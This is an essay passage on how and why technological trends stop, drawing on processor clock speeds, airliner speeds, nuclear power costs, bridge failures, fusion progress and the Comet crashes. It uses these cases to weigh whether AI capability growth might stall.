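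Worst of all, the formula ignores known limits. It gives an 80-year-old an even chance of reaching 160. The aircraft speed record had been rising for 70 years by 1976, so the formula gave a 97% chance that it would rise for at least two more. That forecast failed, and although one miss doesn't refute a probability, an aircraft engineer in 1976 knew a lot about heat, fuel and budgets that the formula leaves out. Alexander accepts this and prefers an explicit model wherever one is available. Lindy's law seems most useful as a check on overconfidence. If the AI trend is dated from 2019, the formula gives it only a 19% chance of continuing for another 30 years and about a 13% chance of ending within a year.

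### What a dated forecast needs

Mathematically, early data cannot show whether a ceiling is near or far away. Nordmann's demand for a causal explanation therefore applies both to people who predict that AI will stall and to people who predict that it will keep improving, whereas Alexander puts the burden of proof on the first group.

To predict when a trend will stall, a forecaster has to identify a specific mechanism that limits growth and can be measured separately from the curve. An epidemic, for example, cannot infect more people than there are in the population. Hubbert correctly predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970, partly because he worked from estimates of how much oil American wells could ultimately yield. His longer-run forecast was wrong because new drilling methods raised that amount.

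Forecasters did predict the current slowdown in solar power. According to Joule Post, the research firm BloombergNEF expects China to install 243 GW in 2026, down from 383 GW in 2025, because auctions have replaced fixed payments and there is too much power at midday. China announced the change in payments in early 2025. Later that year, the IEA forecast that world installations would drop from almost 600 GW in 2025 to just over 500 GW in 2026, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Its 2025 figure was again too low, but it got the direction right. The slowdown may not last, as the research firm GlobalData expects growth to resume from 2027, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026).

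A forecaster who knows the mechanism can work with a rough estimate of the limit. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and a physical limit lies 1,000 times above today's level. At that pace, the quantity would reach the limit in about ten years. If the true limit is twice as high, it would get there only one year later.

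## Physical limits and costs: processor speed and aircraft speed

Airliners stopped getting faster in 1958, and processor clock speeds almost stopped rising around 2004. Engineers understood the physics behind both trends well in advance. Clock speeds stalled because faster chips produced too much heat. Aircraft could have kept getting faster, but too few people would pay for the extra speed.

### Dennard scaling

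A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes each second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps. The processor works by turning tiny switches, called transistors, on and off. The power that a switch uses is roughly

P = CV²f

Here C is capacitance, the charge that the switch and its wiring store per volt. V is the supply voltage, and f is the number of times the switch operates each second. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, which the chip must release through its surface.

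In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a chip, and its voltage, by the same factor k. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives the arithmetic, in which k is typically about 1.4 for each new generation of chips. The first column of figures in the table shows Dennard's case. The other two columns use the same formula but keep the voltage fixed.

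| Change per generation | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | k² | k² |
| Capacitance, C | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage squared, V² | 1/k² | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed, f | k | k | 1 |
| Heat per unit of area | 1 | k² | k |

While Dennard scaling held, each generation could have twice as many transistors running 40% faster, with no more heat per square millimetre. If the voltage stops falling, the same improvement doubles the heat per area each generation, making it 32 times as high after five generations. Even at a constant clock speed, the extra transistors raise the heat per area by 40% a generation.

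Supply voltages fell slowly, if at all, from the 130-nanometre generation on, which reached the market around 2001, according to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues. A transistor turns on when its voltage passes a threshold, but some current leaks through even below that. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts raises the leakage tenfold. That figure depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't help. Designers can lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, but then the transistor switches more slowly. The insulation inside transistors also couldn't get much thinner. According to the blog Shape of Code, it leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick.

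Chips had been getting hotter before that. *CPU DB*, a study based on a Stanford database of 790 processors, found that power per unit of area rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005. One reason is that designers had raised clock speeds faster than smaller transistors alone allowed. They did this by splitting the work on each instruction into shorter steps, from two stages in Intel's 80386 of 1985 to more than thirty in a late Pentium 4. *CPU DB* estimates that without such design changes, processors in the early 2010s would have run at only about 500 megahertz. But short steps use a lot of energy, and designers can't keep dividing the work for ever. Heat therefore undermined both causes of the clock-speed trend, smaller transistors and shorter steps, at about the same time.

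### Intel's 20 GHz forecast

The figures for 1971 and for 2001 onwards come from *CPU DB*, Sutter's *The Free Lunch Is Over* (2004), Intel (2024) and Intel (2026).

| Year | Intel processor | Clock speed (GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 4004 | 0.00074 |
| 1985 | 80386 | 0.016 |
| 1993 | Pentium | 0.066 |
| 2000 | Pentium III | 1 |
| 2001 | Pentium 4 | 2 |
| 2004 | Pentium 4 | 3.4 |
| 2024 | Core i9-14900KS | 6.2 (maximum) |
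| 2026 | Core Ultra X9 388H, for laptops | 5.1 (maximum) |

Clock speed grew by about 30% a year from 1971 to 2001 and by about 3% a year from 2004 to 2024. If the earlier pace had continued after 2004, the 2024 chip would have run at about 650 GHz.

Few forecasters expected processor speeds to stall. In June 2001 Intel (2001) announced that it would build processors with a billion transistors, running at close to 20 GHz and below one volt, in about 2007. Intel launched a chip with 1.72 billion transistors in July 2006, but its processors in 2007 ran at 3 to 4 GHz. In February 2002 Markoff's *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* reported in the *New York Times* that chip speeds were doubling more often than every 18 months. Intel had just run part of a processor at 10 GHz in the laboratory.

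Markoff described the recent past correctly. Clock speeds had doubled from 1 to 2 GHz in about a year and a half, so growth was at its fastest just before it stopped. The trend resembles Sandberg and colleagues' artificial curve, which looks exponential until it suddenly bends. Fitting a logistic curve to clock speeds in 2002 would not have helped forecasters foresee the stop.

The formula for heat did give a warning. Dennard pointed out in 1974 that not every voltage in a transistor could keep shrinking. In February 2001, four months before the 20 GHz forecast, the Intel executive Pat Gelsinger warned that, if the trend continued, chips would match a nuclear reactor's heat per unit of area by about 2005. Yet that November, Intel (2001) still said the industry had "only recently begun to identify" the technical barriers. Knowing the mechanism didn't improve forecasts much while forecasters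 expected engineers to find a way round it.

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, its planned successor to the Pentium 4. CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* put the chip's expected power draw at around 100 watts, which is difficult to cool with an ordinary heat sink. The *New York Times* reported in *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004) that Intel would put two processor cores on a chip instead of speeding up a single one. That autumn Intel also dropped its 4 GHz Pentium. In Internet News's *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans*, a spokesman said Intel could make such a chip but would need more resources to produce it in high volume. Cost was therefore a factor as well as heat. Enthusiasts using liquid helium have since pushed processors slightly past 9 GHz, but that equipment is impractical for an office.

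### What kept growing

Adding cores can save power because a slower processor can run at a lower voltage. Two cores at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed. If the lower speed allows a 30% lower voltage, each operation takes about half the energy (0.7² = 0.49), so the pair uses about half the power of the single core. Horowitz and colleagues note that the work must divide into parts that can run in parallel, and that dividing it adds some overhead.

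Most software of the time didn't divide in this way. Sutter, a programmer, warned that two 3 GHz cores are not the same as one 6 GHz core and that most existing programs would gain little without a redesign. The stall therefore did hurt some uses of computers. But single cores kept improving, because designers found ways to do more work in each step. *CPU DB* shows gains with every new design into the early 2010s, although some of them came from better software tools. On one benchmark, scores rose 18-fold with no change to the hardware.

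Transistor counts rose throughout. The 4004 had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's Rubin, an AI chip announced in January 2026, has 336 billion. That is about 195 times as many as Intel's largest chip of 2006, though Rubin consists of two pieces of silicon in one package. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) gives its speed as up to 50 million billion low-precision operations a second, five times that of the previous design. Nvidia lists 896 "tensor cores" on the chip, units built to multiply large grids of numbers. Running a neural network mostly involves such multiplications, and many units can work on different parts of a grid at once. AI could therefore use the kind of computing power that kept growing after 2004.

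This growth has become harder to sustain. Shape of Code (2026) notes that transistors have shrunk more slowly since about 2014 and that the names of chip generations no longer correspond to any measured size. The industry has also needed far more researchers to keep Moore's law going.

### Airliner speeds

Most of the speeds below come from Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, but the 707's speed comes from Boeing. The last column shows how long each aircraft would take to fly 5,500 km, roughly the distance from London to New York, nonstop at cruising speed.

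| Airliner | Decade of first service | Cruising speed (km/h) | Hours for 5,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junkers G 24 | 1920s | 170 | 32 |
| Douglas DC-3 | 1930s | 333 | 17 |
| Boeing Stratocruiser | 1940s | 480 | 11 |
| Boeing 707 | 1950s | 966 | 5.7 |
| Concorde | 1970s | 2,180 | 2.5 |
| Boeing 787 | 2010s | 900 | 6.1 |

Between the mid-1920s and 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service, airliner speed doubled about every 13 years. If that had continued, airliners in 2026 would fly at around 35,000 km/h, faster than a satellite in low orbit. Instead, the Boeing 787 is slightly slower than the 707.

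Each doubling of speed saves half as many hours as the one before. The 707 saved almost six hours on this route compared with the Stratocruiser. Concorde added more km/h than the 707 had, but saved only about three more hours. Even an infinitely fast aircraft could save at most the 5.7 hours the 707 took.

### Why flying faster costs so much

The air resistance, or drag, on an aircraft at a given height is

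D = ½ρv²C_D A

where ρ is the density of the air, v is speed, A is the aircraft's area and C_D depends on its shape. Power is drag times speed, so it rises with the cube of speed. To fly twice as fast, the aircraft needs eight times the power. The flight takes half as long, so it uses about four times the energy.

Aircraft can avoid much of this by climbing into thinner air. Where the air is a quarter as dense, an aircraft flying twice as fast has the same lift and drag, so it needs only twice the power. But above the speed of sound, an aircraft also creates shock waves, which add drag. A Boeing 747 gets about 17 units of lift for each unit of drag, while Concorde got about 7 at its cruising speed, so Concorde's engines had to produce more than twice as much thrust per tonne of aircraft.

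Heat also limits speed. Air heats up as it is compressed against the front of an aircraft, reaching about T(1 + 0.2M²) kelvins, where T is the surrounding air temperature in kelvins and M is the aircraft's Mach number (its speed as a multiple of the speed of sound). At cruising height, where the air is at about −56°C, this gives −25°C for a 787, 117°C at Mach 2 and over 400°C at Mach 3.3. Ordinary aluminium alloys lose strength if they stay much above 120 or 130°C, which is one reason Concorde flew no faster than about Mach 2. Lockheed built the SR-71, which holds the 1976 speed record, mainly from titanium. According to BoltFlight's *The SR-71 Blackbird*, the metal was expensive and needed entirely new manufacturing methods, and the aircraft leaked fuel on the ground because its panels sealed only once the heat of flight had expanded them.

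Other aircraft have flown faster than the SR-71's 2,193 miles per hour, so that speed was not a physical limit. The X-15, a piloted rocket aircraft launched from a bomber, had reached 4,520 miles per hour in 1967. In 2004 NASA flew a small unpiloted aircraft with an air-breathing engine at nearly Mach 10. Astral Codex Ten describes the speed record as a series of engine types, with a new type taking over each time the previous one reached its limit. It suggests that the series ended because nobody had the "economic/regulatory will" to pay for another. Reconnaissance satellites had also taken over much of the SR-71's work.

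### Why supersonic airliners failed

In the 1960s Boeing's best engineers were working on the 2707, a supersonic airliner meant to fly at about 2,900 km/h. According to Cegłowski, the company's "B team" designed the 747 as a stopgap. Boeing expected to turn 747s into freighters once supersonic aircraft took over the passengers, so it gave them a hump to make them easier to load.

The US government was paying for most of the 2707's development, and Congress cut off the money in 1971, before a prototype was finished. Critics objected to the cost and the noise, and warned that exhaust from a large supersonic fleet would damage the ozone layer. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along the ground, which people hear as a boom. In 1964, Air Force jets produced 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, as many as eight a day, to see how residents would react. By the end,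 about a quarter of those surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. In 1973, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in the United States, which ruled out many of the most profitable routes.

Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. Airlines had taken options on more than 70, but Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs in January 1973, nine months before the oil crisis. Britain and France built 20, including prototypes and test aircraft, and only 14 entered airline service, all with the two countries' national airlines. Concorde carried about 100 people and burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger-mile as an early 747. Boeing built 1,574 of the 747.

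In 1997 a return ticket between New York and London on Concorde cost $7,995, more than thirty times the cheapest fare. It saved about eight hours over the two flights, so passengers were paying around $1,000 for each hour saved. Some were happy to, but most people chose the cheap seat, and airlines ordered aircraft to suit that majority. Nearly everyone would have taken the faster flight if the fares had been equal, so demand for speed was saturated only in the sense that few passengers would pay what the next increase cost.

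As of 2026, there is still no supersonic airliner in service. The American company Boom flew a small demonstrator faster than sound in January 2025 and is developing an airliner for 60 to 80 passengers. Its design speed is Mach 1.7, slower than Concorde. In December 2025 Boom said it would also sell a version of its engine as a power generator for AI data centres. NASA's X-59, whose long, thin shape should reduce the sonic boom to a quiet thump, first flew in October 2025. The legal obstacle is weakening too, since the US president ordered the FAA in June 2025 to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land.

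There is also some interest in greater speeds. *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?* (D'Urso and Cenciotti, 2026) reports that NASA has taken one of its SR-71s off display and that its administrator, Jared Isaacman, promises a new generation of fast research aircraft. New engines could take the old airframe past its known top speed, according to *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?* (Altman, Newdick and Rogoway, 2026). A 1960s design is still a candidate for this work, which shows how little money has gone into developing faster aircraft since then.

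### Cegłowski's "good enough"

Cegłowski told the story of the 747 in 2014 because he expected computing to go the same way. He argued that aviation had faced rising costs, then side effects the public would not tolerate, and finally customers satisfied with what they had, and that computing was now facing all three. Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor, just as Boeing could build a Mach 3 airliner, but he thought neither would, because most people had no use for one. He predicted that the Internet of 2060 would look recognisably like that of 2014.

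He was right about a good deal. Clock speeds have risen only modestly since 2014, and email and web pages still work in much the same way. People had accepted slower processors in exchange for a computer that fitted in a pocket, as he pointed out, and they went on doing so. (He was too generous to Intel about the 20 GHz chip, which is more than twice what even liquid helium has achieved.)

Cegłowski was wrong that the industry was turning away from high performance. Most people still don't need a very powerful computer on their desk, but a few companies want as many as they can get, and the public uses them over the Internet. He was also wrong about AI. He said that serious researchers would describe its progress as "slow and linear", and gave a partial simulation of a worm with 302 neurons as the state of the art. By November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

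Cegłowski mistakenly judged the need for computing power by what people did with computers in 2014, such as taking pictures and browsing the web. Those uses did need little more of it. Sutter had described an older pattern in which software always ends up using the extra speed, sometimes to do more and sometimes just wastefully. Cegłowski saw mainly the waste, and complained of a blog page that took ten seconds to load. Predicting that demand has peaked means assuming that no large new use will appear, which is hard to know in advance.

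The aircraft engineers of 1965 made a different mistake. They extrapolated speed and assumed that faster planes were what would make flying more useful. Flying became far more useful through lower fares, longer range and better safety instead. The science fiction writer Charles Stross, whom Frase quotes in *The Perils of Extrapolation* (2011), observed that people around 1950 expected the big improvements to come in transport, but they came in computing. A limit on one measure is therefore weak evidence of a limit on usefulness, unless nothing else can substitute for that measure. Parallel computing substituted well for clock speed in AI but poorly in many older programs.

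### Could demand for intelligence saturate?

For some tasks, AI models are probably already good enough that users would not notice an improvement. A model that corrects spelling perfectly cannot improve at it, and someone who wants a recipe may not notice which model supplied it. If most customers are like this, they will choose the cheapest adequate model, much as airline passengers chose the cheapest seat. Sales of the best models might then not cover the cost of developing the next ones, and frontier capability could stall for lack of money even though engineers knew how to improve it.

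But the value of faster flight has a limit that the value of intelligence seems to lack. A faster plane can save at most the length of the flight, and each doubling of speed saves half as much time as the last. Doubling an AI's time horizon doubles the skilled work that a single successful task replaces. The value of each doubling may therefore keep rising as long as people have longer tasks they want done, and medicine, engineering and science have no obvious shortage of those. Demand could still level off for other reasons, for instance if checking the results of long tasks takes too much human time, or if a task is worth giving to a model only when it succeeds far more than half the time.

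AI could also succeed with fewer buyers than Concorde, which needed thousands of passengers a week willing to pay the fare. An AI model that could do valuable research would be worth a great deal to a handful of companies, including AI developers, whatever everyone else thought of it. The public could still object to the side effects, as it did to sonic booms, and governments can close a market even when some customers are willing to pay, as the FAA's ban shows.

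Prices should show whether demand for more capable AI is weakening, because buyers would stop paying more for the best model than for last year's. As long as they pay much more for the best model, AI has not reached the point that airliners had by the 1970s, when most airlines were unwilling to pay for more speed.

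## Engineering failure: nuclear power, bridges and fusion

A trend can also stop because machines break or projects go wrong. An accident can lead regulators to demand more expensive designs. A project can run so late and so far over budget that nobody orders another. Designers who have succeeded many times can push a familiar design beyond what experience has shown to work. Nuclear power suffered from accidents and overruns, fusion mainly from delays, and several famous bridges from designs pushed too far. The first jet airliner also crashed repeatedly, but jets still took over air travel within about a decade.

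### Nuclear forecasts and what utilities built

After the 1973 oil crisis, the Nixon administration's plan for energy independence included 1,000 nuclear plants in the United States by 2000, but the country had 104 working reactors that year. Around 1974, the International Atomic Energy Agency forecast between 3,600 and 5,000 GW of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000. Actual capacity was about 350 GW.

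American utilities ordered 253 reactors between 1953 and 2008 but never completed almost half of them, according to Power Magazine's *How to Build an On-Time, On-Budget Nuclear Power Plant*. Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* counts 120 cancelled orders between 1972 and 1982.

Some of this had little to do with engineering. US electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, and utilities planned for that growth to continue. After 1973 it fell to around 3% a year or less, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered.

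### US construction costs before and after Three Mile Island

Costs were rising well before any serious accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, the US Atomic Energy Commission reported in 1968 that nuclear plants had become 15 to 20% more expensive in a single year. Wages and materials accounted for only about 6%. In 1971 an appeals court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the commission had to assess environmental effects much more thoroughly. Licensing stopped for about two years while the commission rewrote its rules. In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Ted Nordhaus estimates that reactors completed under the new rules took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, written before the 1979 accident, described the industry's history as a "rags-to-riches-to-rags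 story".

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped. The two million people living nearby received an average dose of about a sixth of a chest X-ray, and later studies found no detectable effect on health. But the regulator suspended licensing and issued hundreds of new requirements, which also applied to partly built plants. Reactors that were under construction at the time and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and a median construction time 2.2 times as long. American plants completed in the 1960s had taken 40 to 60 months to build, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*. By the late 1970s, the same types of reactor were taking 150 to 200 months.

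This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the accident, because the plants still unfinished in 1979 included those already in trouble. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* that 40% of American cancellations came before the accident. The new rules also did not make every plant expensive. St. Lucie 2 in Florida, finished in 1983 after six years of construction, cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while the most expensive plants of the period cost nearly $11,000.

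### Where the money went

Many products follow an experience curve, on which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Forecasters usually assume that the cost of nuclear plants falls by 1 to 10% per doubling. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that costs across 107 American plants rose by about 115% with each doubling of capacity.

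An average like this could hide falling costs within particular designs, so they also looked at each of the four standard designs American utilities had built most. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

Eash-Gates and colleagues split the cost of one common type of nuclear plant into 61 categories and traced each from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, site supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase, much more than hardware. The US Department of Energy's cost database lists several causes, including new safety codes, design changes during construction, work that crews had to redo and low morale.

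Workers also installed less material per hour. The amount fell by about 14% across American construction over the period studied, and five to six times as quickly in nuclear construction. Interviews with workers suggested that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, had too little room or had to wait for other crews.

Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated how much of this was due to safety rules by examining the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around a reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the rise to safety staff and procedures interrupting work on site. The rest came from design changes and from a decline in performance that no rule directly required.

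The 30% covers only part of the cost of regulation. Some of the design changes were also meant to improve safety. Westinghouse's newer reactor, for example, can cool itself without an operator, but its steel shell has to be five times as thick. Nordhaus argues that most of the cost of regulation is built into designs in this way. The estimate also covers only the direct cost of one structure, which made up 3 to 4% of the total cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. Regulation clearly mattered a great deal, but Eash-Gates and colleagues give good reasons to think that poor management of construction sites did too.

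American utilities ran into the same problems when they tried again. At two projects begun in the 2010s, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assume. The owners of one, in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The other, at Vogtle in Georgia, was finished in 2024 and cost more than $30 billion, up from a first estimate of $14 billion.

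### Costs in other countries

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Nordhaus collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* reports that the United States was an outlier. Costs rose much more slowly in many other countries and fell steadily in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs every plant. The researchers concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

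Koomey and colleagues reject that conclusion. They note that in the modern era costs fell only in South Korea, where the figures come from the utility and have not been independently audited. They also argue that the falling costs of small demonstration reactors in the 1950s are weak evidence of what happens to costs for plants many times larger.

Their other main objection is that Lovering and colleagues used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. Leaving it out matters more the longer a plant takes to build. If a builder borrows at 8% and spends at an even rate, interest adds about 23% to the cost of a plant that takes five years and about 93% to one that takes fifteen. Overnight costs therefore understate how much the American plants of the 1980s cost.

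The critics and Lovering and colleagues both seem right: costs usually rise, but they need not rise as they did in the United States. Costs rose much less in France, which built reactors based on an American design, so the technology alone can't explain the difference. France now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power.

Koomey and colleagues see a more general pattern. Workers build each nuclear plant on site, over many years and under local rules, so experience gained in one country is of limited use in another. Factories, by contrast, make solar panels by the million, and costs have fallen with every expansion.

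The collapse in orders took a long time to affect the supply of electricity. World nuclear output kept growing into the 2000s as builders finished plants already under way, and was about the same in 2024 as in 2006.

### Bridge failures thirty years apart

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. They noticed that major failures of well-established types of bridge had occurred about 30 years apart. The table draws on Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* and a 2004 article by the engineer Henry Petroski in American Scientist.

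| Year | Bridge | Type | What the designers neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Cast-iron girder with wrought-iron ties | Sideways buckling, which the ties made worse |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss | The force of the wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Buckling of parts under compression |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Movement of the deck in wind |
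| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Buckling of thin plates with small defects |

Sibly and Walker found that the engineers had generally followed the accepted methods of their day. In early bridges of a given type, some effect is too small to matter, so the design method ignores it. Each success encourages designers to make the next bridge longer or lighter. Eventually the neglected effect becomes the most important one, and by then few engineers remember why the method was safe.

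The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed after engineers had stopped guarding against a known danger. In the 1850s designers of suspension bridges knew that wind could destroy a flexible deck, so they added stiffening trusses and extra cables. These worked so well that by the 1900s engineers had largely stopped thinking about the danger, and over time they left out the stiffening to make new bridges slimmer. The Tacoma deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge. Relative to its length, it was also less than half as wide. It collapsed in a 42-mile-per-hour wind four months after it opened.

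The mechanism is convincing, but the 30-year cycle is not, because it rests on four gaps between five dates that the researchers picked out of 143 accidents. Sibly and Walker offered the timing as a point for discussion and suggested it might be a coincidence. They thought that if the cycle is real, knowledge lost between one generation of engineers and the next could be the cause.

In 1993 Petroski used the cycle to suggest that another major failure might come around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables running to a tower. No such bridge fell. Petroski instead counted two new footbridges, in Paris and London, as the predicted failures because they swayed when people walked on them and closed within days of opening. They fit the mechanism, since designers had ignored the sideways push of walking crowds. But nobody died, the bridges reopened after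 repairs, and counting them makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong. Petroski also excluded the 2007 collapse of a Minneapolis road bridge because undersized steel plates caused it.

None of these failures permanently stopped bridge spans from growing. Quebec's builders finished their bridge in 1917, and its 549-metre span is still the world's longest cantilever span. Suspension bridges then replaced cantilevers for the longest spans. Their record span was 1,280 metres when Tacoma Narrows fell and hardly changed until the 1960s, but it reached 1,991 metres in 1998 and 2,023 metres in 2022. Engineers tested later designs in wind tunnels and rebuilt the Tacoma bridge with a stiffer deck. Cable-stayed spans have also kept growing, with dampers to control the vibrations that worried Petroski.

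### Fusion's triple product

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so they have to be extremely hot to join. Progress depends on the fuel's density (n), its temperature (T) and how long it holds its heat (τ). *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains how these determine the energy gain (Q), the fusion energy released divided by the energy used to heat the fuel.

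In a simplified calculation, each cubic metre of fuel heats itself at a rate of n²RE/4. Here R measures how readily nuclei react at a given temperature, and E is the part of each reaction's energy that stays in the fuel. The fuel loses heat at a rate of 3nT/τ. Setting the two equal and multiplying both sides by T gives the condition for the fuel to keep itself hot:

nTτ = 12T²/(RE)

Between about 100 and 250 million degrees, R rises roughly in proportion to T², so the right-hand side barely changes. The target for the "triple product", nTτ, is therefore about 3,000 in the units of the table below. A power plant can work with somewhat less if operators keep heating the fuel from outside.

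The table gives the best results from tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that use magnets to hold the fuel in place. The figures come from Wurzel and Hsu (2025), *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

| Year | Machine | Triple product (10¹⁸ keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 0.02 |
| 1972 | ST | 0.24 |
| 1976 | PLT | 3.2 |
| 1978 | Alcator A | 24 |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 120 |
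| 1991 | JET | 610 |
| 1995 | TFTR | 790 |
| 2027 (projected) | SPARC | About 6,200 |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER | 7,400 |

The triple product doubled about every 14 months between 1969 and 1984, then only about every four years until 1995. No tokamak has beaten the 1995 record. At the average pace from 1969 to 1995, the triple product would have reached ITER's level by about 2000.

The triple product isn't a perfect measure. TFTR set its record partly by running much hotter than a power plant would, and JET achieved a higher energy gain in 1997 with a lower triple product. JET's last experiments, in 2021 and 2023, aimed to sustain fusion for longer, and set records for total energy. But even judged by energy gain, no tokamak has beaten JET's 1997 result.

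### Why tokamaks paused, and the state of fusion in 2026

A larger volume of fuel loses heat more slowly, so the next step was to build a much bigger machine. ITER should hold its heat for 3.7 seconds, compared with 0.28 seconds for TFTR. But no country wanted to pay for a machine that size alone. The United States cut its fusion budget by about a third in 1996, closed TFTR in 1997 and withdrew from ITER for several years.

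Thirty-five nations are now building the ITER fusion reactor in France. Construction began in 2010, with operation planned for 2018. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that ITER's council moved the date to 2025, and that the latest plan starts fusion experiments, with deuterium alone, in 2035. The project also had to repair sections of the reactor vessel that did not fit together accurately and cooling pipes that had cracked, problems it disclosed in 2022. Europe's share of the cost has risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026).

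Assembly has recently gone better. Crews installed the sixth of nine core modules in July 2026, almost six months early, and the seventh in November, as Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports. ITER's goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10, but it will not generate electricity.

Meanwhile, a different approach has overtaken tokamaks. The National Ignition Facility in California crushes a tiny fuel capsule with lasers. In December 2022 it became the first machine to release more fusion energy than it put into the target, with a gain of 1.5, and by April 2025 it had reached 4.13. These figures don't count the far larger amount of electricity that the lasers consume. *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026) notes that no fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than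 its facility uses.

Stronger magnets may restart progress in tokamaks. Fusion power per cubic metre rises roughly with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field allows about sixteen times as much power in the same space. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is using new superconductors to build SPARC, a far smaller machine than ITER that should run at about four times the density. The company raised another $1 billion in August 2026, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (World Nuclear News, 2026). Its chief executive said SPARC was about 80% complete, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026). *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) presents the company's case that SPARC will release more energy than it takes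 to heat the fuel. If SPARC does so in 2027, the pause in tokamak gain will have lasted 30 years.

Investors expect progress in fusion, and start-ups in the field raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026. But a working power plant is a harder goal, and experts still disagree about when one will be built.

### The Comet and the jet airliners that followed

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. In January 1954 one broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers made dozens of changes without knowing the cause. Flights resumed in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21, and the authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

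Investigators at Farnborough in England put a Comet cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as happens on each flight. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights the cabin burst. Stress at the corners of its openings was much higher than the designers had calculated, and tiny cracks grew there until the metal gave way. This was the kind of failure Sibly and Walker described, because slower airliners, with lower cabin pressure, had never put so much stress on the metal.

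Within months the industry knew what was wrong, and the remedies were fairly cheap: thicker metal, better-shaped openings and more thorough testing. Boeing flew the 707 prototype in July 1954, three months after the second crash. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-104 began carrying passengers in 1956, and an improved Comet and the 707 both entered transatlantic service in October 1958. The crashes ended de Havilland's lead but delayed jet travel by only a few years.

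### When failure stops a trend

| Case | Time to build the next one | Remedy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet airliners, 1954 | A few years | Stronger cabins and better tests | Jets took over within about a decade |
| Suspension bridges, 1940 | A few years | Stiffer decks and wind-tunnel tests | Spans grew again from the 1960s |
| US nuclear power, 1979 | 12 to 17 years | Hundreds of new requirements | Almost no new plants |
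| Tokamaks, 1995 | About 25 years for ITER | A much larger machine or stronger magnets | No record for over 30 years |

The number of deaths doesn't explain the pattern. The two Comet crashes of 1954 killed 56 people, and Three Mile Island killed nobody.

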